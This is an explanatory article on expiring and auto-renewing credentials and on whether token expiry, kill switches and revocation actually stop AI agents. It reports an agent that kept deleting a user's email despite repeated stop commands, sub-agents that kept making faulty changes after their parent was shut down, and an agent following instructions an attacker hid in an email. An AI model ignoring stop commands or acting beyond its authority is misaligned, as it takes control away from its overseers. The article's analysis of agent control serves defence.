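# Expiring Permissions That Renew Automatically or by Habit

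## How a permission expires and how it is renewed

An expiring permission is a right to use something, and that right ends at a set time unless a person or a program renews it. Computer systems constantly issue such permissions, for example to apps that read a user's calendar and to websites that prove their identity to browsers. Renewing short-lived permissions by hand would be a nuisance, so most systems renew them automatically, and few users notice.

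In 2026 several researchers proposed expiry as a way to stop AI agents, which are systems that use an AI model to act through tools and accounts, often for hours without a person present. An operator could stop an agent by doing nothing, because the agent's access would run out. That works if renewal needs something the agent cannot supply itself. If software renews the access automatically, or people approve each renewal without looking, it is much less clear that expiry would stop the agent.

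### A mailbox and a one-hour token

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to sort and answer the mail in its accounts mailbox, which is hosted on Microsoft's Exchange Online. An administrator agreed once, on a consent screen, that the agent may read and send mail there. Since then, the agent's software has attached a token to every request. The token is a string of characters that the mail service accepts as proof of permission. By default, Microsoft gives each token a random lifetime between 60 and 90 minutes, so that renewals do not all arrive at once. When the token expires, the software fetches another and the agent carries on.

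An agent's grant and its credential have separate lifetimes. The *grant* is the underlying permission. Here, it allows the agent to read and send mail in this mailbox, on the administrator's authority, until a certain date or with no end date. The *credential*, in this case the token, is what the agent shows to use the grant. Someone who says the agent's access "expires in an hour" is talking about the credential, and the grant may have years left. An agent may also hold a valid token but lack the authority for a particular action, a distinction that *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats as basic.

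The agent is the *holder* of the credential. The *issuer* is the system that issues credentials and can refuse to issue the next one. For this mailbox, it is Microsoft Entra, the company's identity service. The *decider* is the person, rule or model that determines whether a renewal should happen, though some systems have none. For the mailbox, the decider is a set of rules. At each renewal, Entra checks whether the account is still active and whether the request satisfies the administrators' policies, but nobody checks whether the company still wants an agent to answer its mail.

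### Access tokens, refresh tokens and certificates

The mailbox token is an *access token*, a short-lived credential that a program sends with each request to a service. The term comes from OAuth 2.0, the standard by which one program obtains limited access to an account held elsewhere, which Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, set out. (Hardt uses "authorization grant" for a credential that a program trades for its first token, which is narrower than the grant described above.)

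A *refresh token* is a second, longer-lived credential that the software sends only to the issuer, never to the mail service. The software uses it when the mail service rejects an expired access token, or when the software has tracked the time and knows the token has expired. The issuer checks the refresh token and returns a new access token, sometimes with a new refresh token as well. According to the developer guide *Access Token Lifetime*, a program can do all this without involving the user. The guide also explains that many services accept an access token based on its contents alone, without looking it up in a database, so they cannot directly cancel it early. A short lifetime forces the program to return to the issuer, which can then refuse to issue a new token.

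An agent can also renew its access without a refresh token. Google offers service accounts, which belong to a program rather than a person. The program signs a request with its private key, receives an access token, and repeats the process when the token expires, all without a user taking part.

A *certificate* is a signed statement from an issuer that a given cryptographic key belongs to a given name, such as that of a website or program. Nobody can edit its end date, so renewing a certificate means getting a new one. Website certificates last for weeks or months. Programs that identify themselves to each other inside a data centre often use certificates that expire much sooner. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) puts the usual life of a short-lived certificate at 5 to 15 minutes.

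### The lease

In the 1980s, the Internet's domain name system already limited how long machines kept an address they had looked up. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989), two computer scientists at Stanford, proposed a time limit for copies of files. A workstation runs faster if it keeps a copy of a file it has read from a server, but the copy goes stale when another machine changes the original. While the lease lasts, the workstation can safely use its copy because the server lets nobody change the file without the leaseholder's approval. After the lease expires, the workstation has to check with the server before using the copy again.

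In their example, a workstation runs the typesetting program latex under a 10-second lease. If it runs the program again 5 seconds later, it can use its cached copy without contacting the server. If an administrator installs a new version, the server first asks every leaseholder to approve the change. If a leaseholder has crashed or dropped off the network, the server waits for that machine's lease to expire and then makes the change.

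The scheme works because both sides can act safely without hearing from each other. When the lease expires, the workstation stops using its copy and the server can stop waiting for the workstation. Using measurements from V, an experimental operating system, Gray and Cheriton estimated that with no file sharing, a 10-second lease would also cut the messages needed to keep copies up to date to a tenth of the number required to check on every read.

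Gray and Cheriton's design relies on the workstation to stop using a lease once it expires, which matters when the leaseholder is an AI agent with a mailbox. They assumed that machines may crash or lose contact but do not ignore an expired lease, and that the machines' clocks run at roughly the right speed. Access tokens still depend on the clocks, but they don't depend on the agent's compliance, because the mail service checks each token and rejects an expired one whatever the agent does.

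A workstation may extend its leases before they expire to save time later, but Gray and Cheriton also noted in passing that an idle machine would then keep requesting extensions for files nobody was using. In their system, this caused some extra traffic and occasionally delayed another machine. When the lease is a permission to read and send a company's mail, renewing it this way lets access continue after everyone has forgotten about it.

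### Revoking, refusing and letting lapse

Revoking the mailbox agent's credential cancels it before it expires. This takes effect immediately only if every service that accepts the credential is notified. Microsoft Entra can send these notices to some of Microsoft's own services, but Microsoft warns that they can take up to 15 minutes to arrive. Programs that use this system receive tokens that last up to 28 hours, so if a notice never arrives, the agent could keep its access for more than a day.

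Refusing to renew a token is simpler than revoking it early, because the change has to be made only at the issuer. An administrator disables the account, the issuer stops granting tokens, and, according to Microsoft, access ends when the current token expires. Many browser-based applications are an exception, because they create their own session after the first sign-in and may not return to the issuer for a long time.

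A credential that is not renewed expires without anyone deciding to end access. Expiry is an attractive way to stop an agent because no message has to reach it. The operator does not need to know where the agent is running or how many copies exist, and the agent does not need to cooperate. Deochake describes a coding agent that starts 50 sub-agents, each with a one-hour token, and then begins to produce faulty patches. The operator shuts down the main agent, but the sub-agents are not notified and keep changing code until their tokens expire. That can mean up to an hour of faulty changes, but all 50 stop without anyone having to find them. If each sub-agent also had a refresh token, it could renew its access and continue.

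Messages to an agent sometimes fail to stop it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reported that an agent running on the OpenClaw software was trying to delete Yue's email despite repeated commands to stop. By Yue's account, the agent had lost an instruction to ask for approval first when its software condensed the conversation (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1542*, 2026). Yue wrote, "I couldn't stop it from my phone," in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, and had to run to the computer that hosted the agent. The episode supports having a stop that does not pass through the agent, but it gives little support for one-hour tokens, since an agent can empty an inbox in far less than an hour.

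Ending an agent's access also does not undo what the agent has already started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that places a message in a queue. The operator then cancels the task, revokes its token and sees the process exit, but another machine can still pick up the message and act on it. The same can happen when a permission expires. Copied data also remains after access ends. The AI Incident Database (2026) records that in August 2026 the AI assistant Instinct was still working from stored copies of Claire Vo's email after Vo had disconnected it from Google.

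### How long access lasts after a refusal

If software fetches a new access token exactly when the old one expires, and someone tells the issuer to refuse further renewals, access continues until the current token expires. A token with a lifetime of *T* minutes that is already *r* minutes old gives another *T* − *r* minutes of access. The remaining access is longest, at the full *T*, when the refusal comes just after a renewal. It averages *T*/2 if the refusal is equally likely to come at any point in the token's life. For a one-hour token, the maximum is 60 minutes and the average is 30.

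If Microsoft's random token lifetimes are spread evenly between 60 and 90 minutes, the longest delay is 90 minutes and the average is about 38. The average is slightly more than half the 75-minute mean lifetime because a random moment is more likely to fall within a long token's lifetime than a short one's. Software that renews early adds to the delay. If it fetches the next token when *e* minutes remain, the average becomes (*T* + *e*)/2, or 32.5 minutes for a one-hour token renewed five minutes early. A service whose clock runs a minute behind the issuer's adds another minute.

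This leaves out the time before the refusal. Let *D* be the time from when the agent should lose its access to when someone tells the issuer. The total delay is then *D* plus the time left on the token. If the company takes three days to notice that something is wrong, the total delay with a one-hour token averages 72 and a half hours. A five-minute token reduces the average to 72 hours and two and a half minutes.

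If nobody ever refuses a renewal, *D* has no end, and neither does access, however small *T* is. An agent that works for a year renews 8,760 times on one-hour tokens and 105,120 times on five-minute tokens. If every renewal is automatic, the agent's access lasts just as long with the shorter tokens.

Minutes may also be the wrong unit for a fast agent's lease. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) proposes a lease that runs out after a set number of sensitive actions. As with a timed lease, after a refusal the agent can take no more of these actions than the lease has left, but there is no limit if software adds more automatically.

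### Four questions about any renewal

Most recent designs for agents make authority expire. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a scheme in which an agent's extra authority falls back to a small baseline when its lease ends. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) puts a time limit on every permission, so a controller must keep renewing long-lived authority, and each renewal appears in an audit log. This is tidier than a permission with no end date, but the log only records renewals, and a controller that renews permissions on a timer doesn't stop any of them from continuing.

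1. **Who starts the renewal?** For the mailbox it is the agent's own software. It need not be the holder. For widely shared system files, Gray and Cheriton had the server send out extensions unasked, and when someone wanted to change a file the server simply left it out of the next round.

2. **Who can refuse it?** The issuer always can, in the sense that it is able to withhold the next credential. What matters is who can make it do so, and whether that person knows the grant exists. An administrator can disable the mailbox agent's account; the employee who reads the agent's replies perhaps cannot.

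3. **What evidence does the decider look at?** Entra's rules concern the account and the circumstances of the request. They would catch a dismissed employee whose account an administrator has closed. An agent that has started sending nonsense to suppliers from an account in good standing would pass.

4. **What happens if nobody acts?** For the mailbox the answer depends on who "nobody" is. If the agent's software does nothing, access ends within the hour. If the people do nothing, the software renews and access goes on.

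## Idle limits and fixed ceilings on renewable credentials

Most issuers can put two kinds of time limit on a refresh token. An *idle limit* moves forward each time the software uses the token, so it runs out only after a period without use. A *fixed ceiling* is an end date that the issuer sets at the time of the grant, and neither use nor renewal can move it. Vendors often call these sliding and absolute expiry. An idle limit alone will never stop an agent that keeps using its token, but a ceiling will, provided the issuer keeps it fixed.

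### What happens in a refresh exchange

Suppose the mailbox agent uses a refresh token to replace each expired access token. Hardt's standard requires the issuer to check, before returning a new access token, that it issued this refresh token to this program and that the refresh token is still valid. A program with its own secret or key must also prove its identity. If the issuer also sends a new refresh token, the program must discard the old one.

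The issuer checks both limits at each exchange. With an idle limit of length *I*, it refuses the exchange if more than *I* has passed since the last one. With a ceiling of length *A*, it refuses if more than *A* has passed since the start of the grant. A successful exchange resets the idle clock but does not extend the ceiling. No person takes part in the exchange, so the idle clock restarts without anyone's approval.

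*Managing Refresh Tokens with the exp Claim in OAuth 2.0*, from the identity company Okta, gives a small example. A program receives a refresh token at 4:00 with an idle limit of 10 minutes and a maximum life of 30 minutes. It uses the token at 4:10, which moves the expiry to 4:20, and again at 4:20, which moves it to 4:30. Further uses at 4:23 and 4:25 don't extend the expiry, because the token reaches its maximum life at 4:30.

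### An agent that polls every five minutes

Let *r* be the time between refreshes. If *r* is shorter than the idle limit *I* and there is no ceiling, every refresh succeeds and access never ends. If *r* is longer than *I*, the first refresh fails and the agent has only the time left on its access token. With a ceiling *A*, refreshes made within the idle limit succeed until *A* and fail after it, however small *r* is.

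Now suppose the agent polls the mailbox (checks it for new mail) every five minutes, and its access token lasts an hour. The first eleven checks use the existing token and never reach the issuer. The twelfth finds the token expired and triggers a refresh, so *r* is one hour, not five minutes. Under a 30-day idle limit, the agent refreshes about 720 times in a period when one refresh would have been enough. It could stop for four weeks and then resume without anyone's permission.

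The idle limit does end the access of an agent that has stopped running. If the company switches off the machine and forgets about it, the refresh token expires 30 days after the last exchange, and nobody who later finds a copy can use it. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, applied a similar test when it introduced token expiry in 2026. The change affected tokens last used more than 90 days before 2 February.

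The company might instead abandon the mailbox and leave the agent running. The agent then checks an empty inbox every five minutes, and the issuer sees the same hourly refreshes as before. An idle limit checks whether the software is running, but that is weak evidence that anyone still wants it to run.

A 90-day ceiling would end that agent's access on day 90, or up to an hour later if the issuer doesn't shorten the last access token to fit. The ceiling also limits *D*, the time before anyone tells the issuer to refuse. An agent that becomes unwanted at a random point in a 90-day grant keeps its access for another 45 days on average, and for 90 at most. But a wanted agent also stops on day 90, perhaps halfway through a task, unless someone renews the grant. A 30-day ceiling reduces the average to 15 days, but a company with 200 such agents would have to renew about 2,400 grants a year instead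 of about 800.

Duende Software's *Security Is a Spectrum* describes an inactivity timeout in the company's identity server that treats a refresh as a sign that the user is active. If access tokens last longer than the timeout, the program doesn't need to refresh in time, so the server receives no sign of activity and the timeout "silently does nothing". Duende calls this the most common misconfiguration. Even with the right settings, a program that refreshes on a timer signals activity when the user is away.

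### What the OAuth standards require

"The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework" (Hardt, 2012) describes refresh tokens as "typically long-lasting" and leaves their lifetime to the issuer. It sets no idle limit or maximum lifetime and does not say whether a replacement token keeps the old one's end date, so refreshing can prolong a permission indefinitely. Refreshing cannot widen the permission, because the replacement must have exactly the same scope, which is the list of things the program may do.

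In January 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, issued *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues. The document recommends that refresh tokens expire when a program has been inactive for some time. The issuer chooses how long, perhaps according to how sensitive the grant is, and may also cancel refresh tokens after a password change or a logout. The recommendations on refresh tokens set no maximum total lifetime, so an issuer can follow them and still let an active agent refresh for ten years.

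An idle limit is a reasonable defense against stolen tokens, since a token that its owner has stopped using is useful mainly to a thief, but it is a poor way to stop an agent that is still working.

Programs that run in a web browser face stricter rules, but these too leave room for indefinite access. *OAuth 2.0 for Browser-Based Applications* (Parecki, De Ryck and Waite, 2026), while still a draft, required a maximum lifetime *or* an idle limit for refresh tokens, and barred a replacement token from outliving the original's preset expiry. In a GitHub issue, *Clarification on refresh token requirements for browser-based clients*, the developer devinivy asked whether such a program could ever keep a session indefinitely. As devinivy read the draft, an issuer could choose the idle limit alone and, if it tied each token to one program's cryptographic key, let the session go on forever. The answer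 was less clear for issuers that replace the token at every use, because an idle deadline might itself count as a preset expiry.

### A separate end date for the grant

*OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026), a newer proposal from Google, separates the lifetime of the user's authorization (the grant) from the time a refresh token may go unused. The proposal is a draft in the IETF's OAuth working group. Watson issued version 02 in May 2026 and version 03 in July.

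According to Watson, refresh tokens "do not grant authorization or renew authorization". A client can use them only to get new access tokens under an existing authorization. On this view, the mailbox agent's hourly exchange renews its credential but not its grant, which needs its own end date.

Under the draft, the issuer's reply to a program contains two numbers: how long the program may hold the refresh token before exchanging it, and how long the authorization has left. No refresh token or access token may outlast the authorization, which removes the overrun of up to an hour. Watson works through a case in which a user grants access for 10 days and the issuer wants an exchange at least every 7:

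| Day of exchange | Time allowed before the next exchange | Time left on the authorization |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 days | 10 days |
| 2 | 7 days | 8 days |
| 7 | 3 days | 3 days |

The exchange on day 2 restarts the idle clock in full, giving the program until day 9. Another full restart on day 7 would give it until day 14, but the authorization ends on day 10, so the issuer allows only three days. Extra exchanges on days 8 and 9 would not extend that deadline. If the program had waited until day 8 to use its first refresh token, the exchange would have failed with two days left on the authorization, and the program would have had to request access again.

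Extending the authorization takes a separate act by the user. Watson suggests a page on the issuer's site where users can extend their grants. The issuer should then extend any refresh token whose lifetime it had shortened, and the program receives the new expiration date at its next exchange. A program may remind its user that the date is approaching, but it cannot change the date by refreshing.

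One grant can also contain permissions with different end dates. If the mailbox agent may read mail for a year but send it for only a month, Watson recommends that the issuer report the one-month limit. The agent may then request renewal before its reading permission requires it, which is inconvenient but does not accidentally extend any permission.

None of this requires an issuer to set an end date. Version 03 lets an issuer report only the idle timeout, which indicates that the program's authorization is indefinite. An issuer can also send a very large number, such as 315,569,520 seconds (ten years). In practice, the draft would mainly give programs notice of when their access will end. Watson thinks fear of sudden interruptions may have discouraged developers from offering time-limited access, and expects those interruptions to affect people who rely on background programs most.

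Version 03 also adds a rule for services that query the issuer about a refresh token's status without exchanging the token. Such a query must not restart the idle timer. Otherwise, a tool that looks for abandoned tokens could prevent them from expiring by checking their status.

### Lifetime settings in real products

Vendors give customers many choices about how to limit credentials, and several products let an active program keep its access indefinitely under ordinary settings. The clearest example is HashiCorp's Vault, which stores passwords and keys for other programs. Its ordinary tokens have a maximum lifetime, 32 days by default, but its *periodic tokens* have no maximum. Each renewal resets the token's remaining life to a set period, and the program can renew it any number of times.

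HashiCorp intends periodic tokens for long-running services that would break if they had to get new tokens. With a one-hour period, a service that crashes loses its token within the hour, while one that keeps running can hold the same token for years. Vault restarts the hour only when a program asks to renew the token, so reading a secret does not extend access. An administrator who wants a ceiling on the token's total lifetime has to set it when creating the token.

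| System | Idle limit | Fixed ceiling | Can a busy program continue indefinitely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auth0 | 30 days by default, up to a year | Optional, up to a year | Yes, with the ceiling switched off |
| Okta, with a custom access policy | Administrator's choice | Administrator's choice | No, where a maximum applies |
| Okta, organisation's built-in server | None | 90 days | No |
| Microsoft Entra, most programs | 90 days | None by default | Yes |
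| Microsoft Entra, single-page browser applications | None | 24 hours | Only by signing in again |
| Vault periodic tokens | The chosen period | None by default | Yes |

At Auth0, another identity service, a change to the idle limit applies to tokens already in use, but a change to the maximum lifetime applies only to tokens issued afterward. An operator who finds an unwanted agent therefore has to revoke its token, because lowering the maximum will not stop it. Auth0's customers can also write code that overrides the maximum, including during a refresh exchange, so the ceiling is not necessarily fixed.

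Defaults matter because, according to Duende Software, most teams never choose their credential lifetimes and instead ship with the defaults or copy a tutorial's settings. The company considers sliding expiry with a generous ceiling good enough for low-stakes applications. It recommends absolute expiry only, with shorter lifetimes, for banks, hospitals and governments.

### Replacement tokens that restart the clock

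A fixed ceiling can become an idle limit if the issuer restarts it whenever it replaces a credential. Suppose an issuer gives every refresh token a maximum life of 30 days and also replaces the token at each exchange, as many issuers do to detect theft. If the 30 days start again with each replacement, an agent that refreshes hourly always holds a token with almost 30 days left. The agent keeps its access for as long as it continues refreshing, even though no single token exceeds its maximum.

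For most programs, Microsoft Entra's refresh tokens last 90 days, and each use brings a new token with a new lifetime. The token lifetime therefore places no limit on how long the mailbox agent could work, provided it never goes 90 days without using its token. Administrators can impose a fixed limit on users through a separate policy that makes them sign in again after a set time.

An issuer can keep a ceiling fixed only by giving every replacement token the first token's end date. Entra does this for single-page applications, which run entirely in the browser. If the first token expires at noon tomorrow, so does every token descended from it. Auth0 gets the same result by applying the maximum lifetime to the whole "family" of tokens descended from one original.

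These limits also don't affect a service account that never uses refresh tokens. The account can keep operating until someone disables it or its private key stops working.

### A sign-in that nobody has to complete

When a refresh token reaches its ceiling, a program with a user normally sends the user's browser to the issuer's sign-in page. This often doesn't bring a person back into the process, although it should. A contributor to the Okta developer forum thread *How to implement an absolute timeout for OIDC/OAuth applications* explains that an application whose refresh token has expired must return to the authorization page, which relies on an active Okta session in the browser.

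If the user signed in that morning to read a document, the browser still holds a cookie, a record that identifies the session. The issuer recognises the cookie, finds the user's earlier consent, and sends the browser back with a one-time code, which the program exchanges for a new access token and a new refresh token. The time counted towards the ceiling then restarts from zero. Microsoft says of its 24-hour browser tokens that users usually notice only the page reloading.

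Withholding refresh tokens does not guarantee that a person will be involved in renewal, because the standards allow a program to get new tokens through an existing browser session. Hardt says one advantage of using the ordinary browser is that a live session may remove the need to sign in again. OpenID Connect, a sign-in system built on OAuth, has a silent mode in which the program asks the issuer to show no screen, and the issuer either answers from the existing session or returns an error. The IETF's 2025 guidance also lets issuers that give out no refresh tokens rely on cookies and remembered grants to "optimize the user experience".

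A live browser session can extend a program's access beyond the ceiling on its refresh tokens. Let *S* be the longest a browser session can last after the user types a password. A program that signs in silently just before the session ends gets a new refresh token with the full life *A*, so its access can continue for *S* + *A* after the user last typed a password. Duende Software gives 14 days as the default session length in one common configuration of its server. With a 30-day ceiling on refresh tokens, the total is 44 days. If the browser session has only an idle limit, the total has no upper bound.

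A fixed ceiling will stop an agent that depends on a refresh token and runs on a server with no browser, because it can't sign in again through a live browser session. An agent that operates its user's browser is much more likely to get past the ceiling, because it can use the session already open in that browser to complete the sign-in itself.

An issuer can prevent this by measuring the ceiling from the last time a person entered a password or used a fingerprint, and by keeping that date through every silent sign-in. It can also use Watson's separate end date for the authorization. After that date, a browser session still identifies the user, but the issuer needs the user to agree again. This works only if the issuer shows a consent screen instead of reusing the old answer. Watson's draft suggests that the program can request that screen, which leaves the request to the party seeking access.

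## What short lifetimes protect against, and what they do not stop

Most advice to shorten token lifetimes is about theft. According to Microsoft's *Configurable token lifetimes*, a shorter access token lifetime gives an attacker less time to use the token after a compromise, but somewhat reduces performance. An operator who wants to stop an AI agent has a different problem, because the agent obtains and renews its token legitimately. A 15-minute lifetime has very different effects on a thief who has only the access token, a thief who also has the refresh token, and an agent that the company no longer wants.

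### Three holders of a 15-minute token

Suppose the mailbox agent uses 15-minute access tokens, and its software writes one to a log file by mistake. A thief who reads the log can use the token until it expires, which takes at most 15 minutes and seven and a half on average. The thief can't renew it, because the issuer requires a refresh token for that.

GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, compares a 15-minute token with a key that works for 90 days. If both leak, the key can be used for up to 8,640 times as long as the token.

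The ratio compares maximums, and the real gain is often smaller. If the company discovers the leaked key and cancels it after three days, the token's advantage is 288 to 1. The comparison also assumes a single leak. A thief who can keep reading the log gets each new token as it appears, although Flanagan (2024) argues in *Token Lifetimes and Security in OAuth 2.0* that short lifetimes help even then, because a thief who must keep returning is easier to detect. Even 15 minutes can be too long, because some attackers have moved from their first foothold to other systems in under a minute, according to GitGuardian.

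Now suppose the thief copies the refresh token too. The thief can exchange it for a new access token every 15 minutes, and 8,640 of these tokens give the same 90 days of access as the key. A fixed limit on how long the grant can be renewed would end this, but many grants have none. According to Okta's *Refresh access tokens*, a refresh token from a configurable Okta server by default has an unlimited lifetime and expires only after seven days without use.

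The unwanted agent makes the same 96 exchanges a day. The company may have moved its accounts mail elsewhere, or noticed that the agent answers suppliers badly, but nobody has told the issuer. The ratio of 8,640 to 1 measures exposure after theft, so it does not apply here, where nothing has been stolen. How long the agent keeps running depends on when someone refuses a renewal or the grant reaches its ceiling.

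| Holder | Longest access with no ceiling | Longest access with a 90-day ceiling | What could end it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with one access token | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | A token that works only with its owner's key |
| Thief with the refresh token as well | Unlimited | 90 days | The issuer detecting a copied token |
| Agent that nobody wants any more | Unlimited | 90 days | Someone telling the issuer to refuse |

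The older 90-day key can even be better at stopping a forgotten agent. If a person has to replace the key by hand and nobody does, the agent stops on day 90. A company that switches to 15-minute tokens with automatic renewal and no limit on renewals is much safer from leaks, but a forgotten agent will no longer stop by itself.

### Detecting a copied refresh token

*Rotation* means the issuer replaces the refresh token at every exchange and accepts each one only once. Suppose a thief copies the agent's refresh token, R1, at 9:00. At 9:15 the agent's access token expires, and the agent exchanges R1 for a new access token and a new refresh token, R2. The issuer marks R1 as used and records that R2 replaced it.

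At 9:20 the thief presents R1. R1 has already been used, so the issuer concludes that two parties hold copies. According to the IETF guidance, the issuer cannot tell which one is the thief, so it cancels R2, the refresh token still in force. The thief gets nothing, and the agent must get a new authorization. Auth0 gives the same reason for cancelling the newest token in the family, since a thief who had renewed first could otherwise keep renewing.

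If the thief renews first, say at 9:01, the server detects the reuse at 9:15, when the agent presents the spent R1. The thief may have fetched another access token at 9:14, which would work until 9:29. To limit this, Okta also invalidates every access token issued since the user signed in, but a service that checks only a token's contents will still accept those tokens until they expire.

Detection depends on both parties using the token. If the company has already switched off the real agent, nobody else presents a spent token, and the thief can keep renewing. Issuers also have to allow for lost replies, since a program on a poor connection may never receive R2 and have to retry with R1. Okta therefore accepts the old token for another 30 seconds by default, and administrators can set this period anywhere from 0 to 60 seconds. A thief who presents a copy within that period looks like a program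 retrying.

The unwanted agent presents R1, then R2, then R3, each once. It can do this for years without setting off the alarm.

### Tokens bound to a key

An issuer can also make a copied token useless by tying it to a cryptographic key. In the version that signs each request, it works like this:

1. The agent's software creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and sends the public key when it asks for a token.
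2. The issuer links the new token to that public key.
3. The software sends the token with each request, along with a fresh signature made with the private key.
4. The mail service checks that the signature matches the key linked to the token and that nobody is replaying an old signature.

When a token is bound to a key, a thief who finds it in a log cannot use it, even during its 15-minute lifetime, because he cannot produce the required signature. Refresh tokens can be bound the same way. For programs that cannot keep a secret, such as those that run in a browser, the IETF requires issuers to use either key binding or rotation to detect replayed refresh tokens.

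Key binding fails if the thief also obtains the private key, for example by taking over the agent's software. A hardware module can prevent anyone from copying the key, but an intruder on the running machine may still be able to make the module sign requests. The IETF says that in that case the binding at least protects the token while the machine is offline.

Rotation and key binding give the issuer good evidence that the party renewing now is the party that renewed last time, but no evidence that anyone wants the renewal. An agent that has started sending nonsense to suppliers still has the right key and the latest refresh token. So does an agent following instructions that an attacker hid in an incoming email, and that attacker doesn't need to steal a token.

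### Okta's kill switch

When someone refuses to renew an unwanted agent's access, that access ends sooner if its lifetime is short. Okta's 2026 documentation for its AI agent product illustrates this.

Okta calls its control for stopping an agent a kill switch. According to Okta's support article, an administrator must manually disable the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the authorization server that issues its tokens. The agent then cannot obtain new tokens, but tokens it already holds keep working until they expire, unless the administrator also revokes them.

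How long that takes depends on the server. Okta's *What is the lifetime of the JWT tokens* gives a fixed 60 minutes for access tokens from the built-in server, and a range of 5 minutes to 24 hours for servers that customers configure. The five-minute minimum applies even to AI agents. An administrator who uses the switch without revoking tokens may therefore wait up to five minutes at the shortest setting and up to 24 hours at the longest.

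The delay before anyone uses the switch can matter more, because policy violations and odd behaviour do not trigger it automatically. Okta says it plans to add automatic triggers. Until then, it tells customers who need a quick response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for their staff.

Okta's sales material is less consistent. The product announcement describes a kill switch that can instantly revoke all access tokens. The datasheet applies "instant" to blocking new token requests and future authorizations, which is closer to the support article. A buyer who read only the announcement could easily expect the agent to stop at once.

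If an agent's requests go through Okta's Agent Gateway, deactivating the agent also blocks requests that carry unexpired tokens, according to Okta's help pages. The gateway sits between the agent and the tools it uses, so it can reject each request as it arrives. *Agent gateway lets Okta police AI agent runtime actions* (Anthony, 2026) quotes Okta's product president, Ric Smith, calling this "a very different transition" for a company that had mostly not been in the path of its customers' requests.

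The token's lifetime hardly affects stopping an agent whose traffic passes through the gateway, but someone still has to decide to deactivate the agent. When Okta (2026) announced the gateway in July, it acknowledged that such controls do not address whether an agent should keep its access over time, and offered periodic access reviews for that purpose.

### What an agent can do before its token expires

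Five minutes may be a long time for software, even though it is short for a person. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026), an engineer at Okta, multiplies an agent's speed by the lifetime of its credential to get the largest number of calls it can make after a refusal. He used a 60-second window. The other columns below apply the same calculation to tokens with longer lifetimes.

| Speed | 60 seconds | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
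|---|---|---|---|
| 1 call a second (roughly a person) | 60 | 300 | 900 |
| 100 calls a second | 6,000 | 30,000 | 90,000 |
| 10,000 calls a second (large cloud system) | 600,000 | 3,000,000 | 9,000,000 |

Parakhin's figures rest on assumed speeds, not on measurements of agents at work. A simulation reproduced the 6,000 exactly, but this was built into its settings, since the simulated agent made 100 calls at every step and its credential lasted 60 steps after the revocation. An agent that waits for a language model to answer before each call is probably much nearer the top row, though a thousand copies of it together would not be.

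Parakhin concludes that agents making more than about 10 calls a second should not hold credentials limited only by time, and proposes a budget of calls instead. In the simulation, an agent with a budget of 50 made 50 unauthorized calls, while the agent with the 60-step credential made 6,000. The drawback is that the agent must check with the issuer once every 50 calls, or every 10 calls with a budget of 10.

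Parakhin points out that a budget limits the number of calls but not the harm they do, since a compromised agent could choose the 50 most damaging ones. The mailbox agent could delete the archive with a single call. Automatic top-ups remove the limit, as they do for any lease counted in actions.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders can fairly answer that short lifetimes were meant only to limit the damage from theft. Microsoft presents them as a limit on the use of compromised tokens, and Flanagan says they must work alongside key binding and revocation. These defenders did not promise that a 15-minute token would end the access of a program entitled to a new one every 15 minutes.

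Theft is also a large enough problem to justify the effort. GitGuardian counted 28.65 million passwords, keys and other secrets newly exposed in public code on GitHub in 2025. GitGuardian sells a product in this area, but its argument for expiry is sound. A stolen token stops working once it expires, even if revocation is slow or some services ignore it. It is a mistake, though, to use the 8,640-to-1 figure from this argument as evidence that an operator can stop an agent quickly.

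GitGuardian also points out that when a token expires, the program has to prove its identity and "pass policy again". The issuer can stop the program at that point by refusing a new token. With 15-minute tokens, it has 96 chances a day to do so, but the mailbox agent's rules would approve a merely unwanted agent every time.

Frequent renewal can also disrupt work, because a renewal that fails in the middle of a task can leave half-finished changes or make the agent repeat an action. This is a good practical reason for longer lifetimes, but the agents that get them are the hardest to watch. GitGuardian suggests 5 to 15 minutes for assistants that work with a user present, 15 to 60 minutes for background jobs, and 1 to 6 hours for some stages of long autonomous work. With a six-hour token, a refusal can take up to six hours to take effect, and three on average, for an agent that may have been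 running all night with nobody watching. GitGuardian also suggests giving each stage of the work its own narrow credential, which reduces what the agent can reach during those hours but does not shorten them.

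## Website certificates that renew themselves, and who can stop them

Website operators were automatically renewing short-lived certificates years before companies gave tokens to AI agents. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit issuer, has offered 90-day certificates since 2015 and encourages site owners to let software renew them. At each renewal, the issuer tests whether the applicant controls the domain name. The test stops some renewals, such as those by a former owner of the domain, but it can't detect that a site has been forgotten by its owner or is now used for fraud.

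### What a certificate asserts

When a browser opens an encrypted connection to a website, the site presents a certificate for TLS (Transport Layer Security), the encryption protocol behind "https" addresses. The most common kind only links the site's key to its domain name. Aas (2015), who headed the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, stressed in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* that it contains nothing about the site's content, its safety or who runs it. A phishing page can therefore have a valid certificate.

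*Stale TLS Certificates* (Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues, 2024), a set of slides for the industry body that sets certificate rules, calls a certificate a "cached attestation". The issuer checks the link between a domain name and a key once, and browsers rely on the result until the certificate expires. Meanwhile, the owner may sell the domain or move to another hosting company, or a thief may copy the key. The certificate is the credential, and the closest thing to a grant behind it is the domain registration.

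### Why expiry replaced revocation

An issuer can revoke a certificate early by adding it to a public list or by answering "revoked" when a browser asks about it. Both methods work only if the browser checks. According to *Stale TLS Certificates* (Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues, 2023), Chrome and Edge did not check ordinary site certificates at the time. Firefox and Safari did, but often accepted the certificate if no answer came, so an attacker who could intercept a visitor's traffic could often get a revoked certificate accepted by blocking the check.

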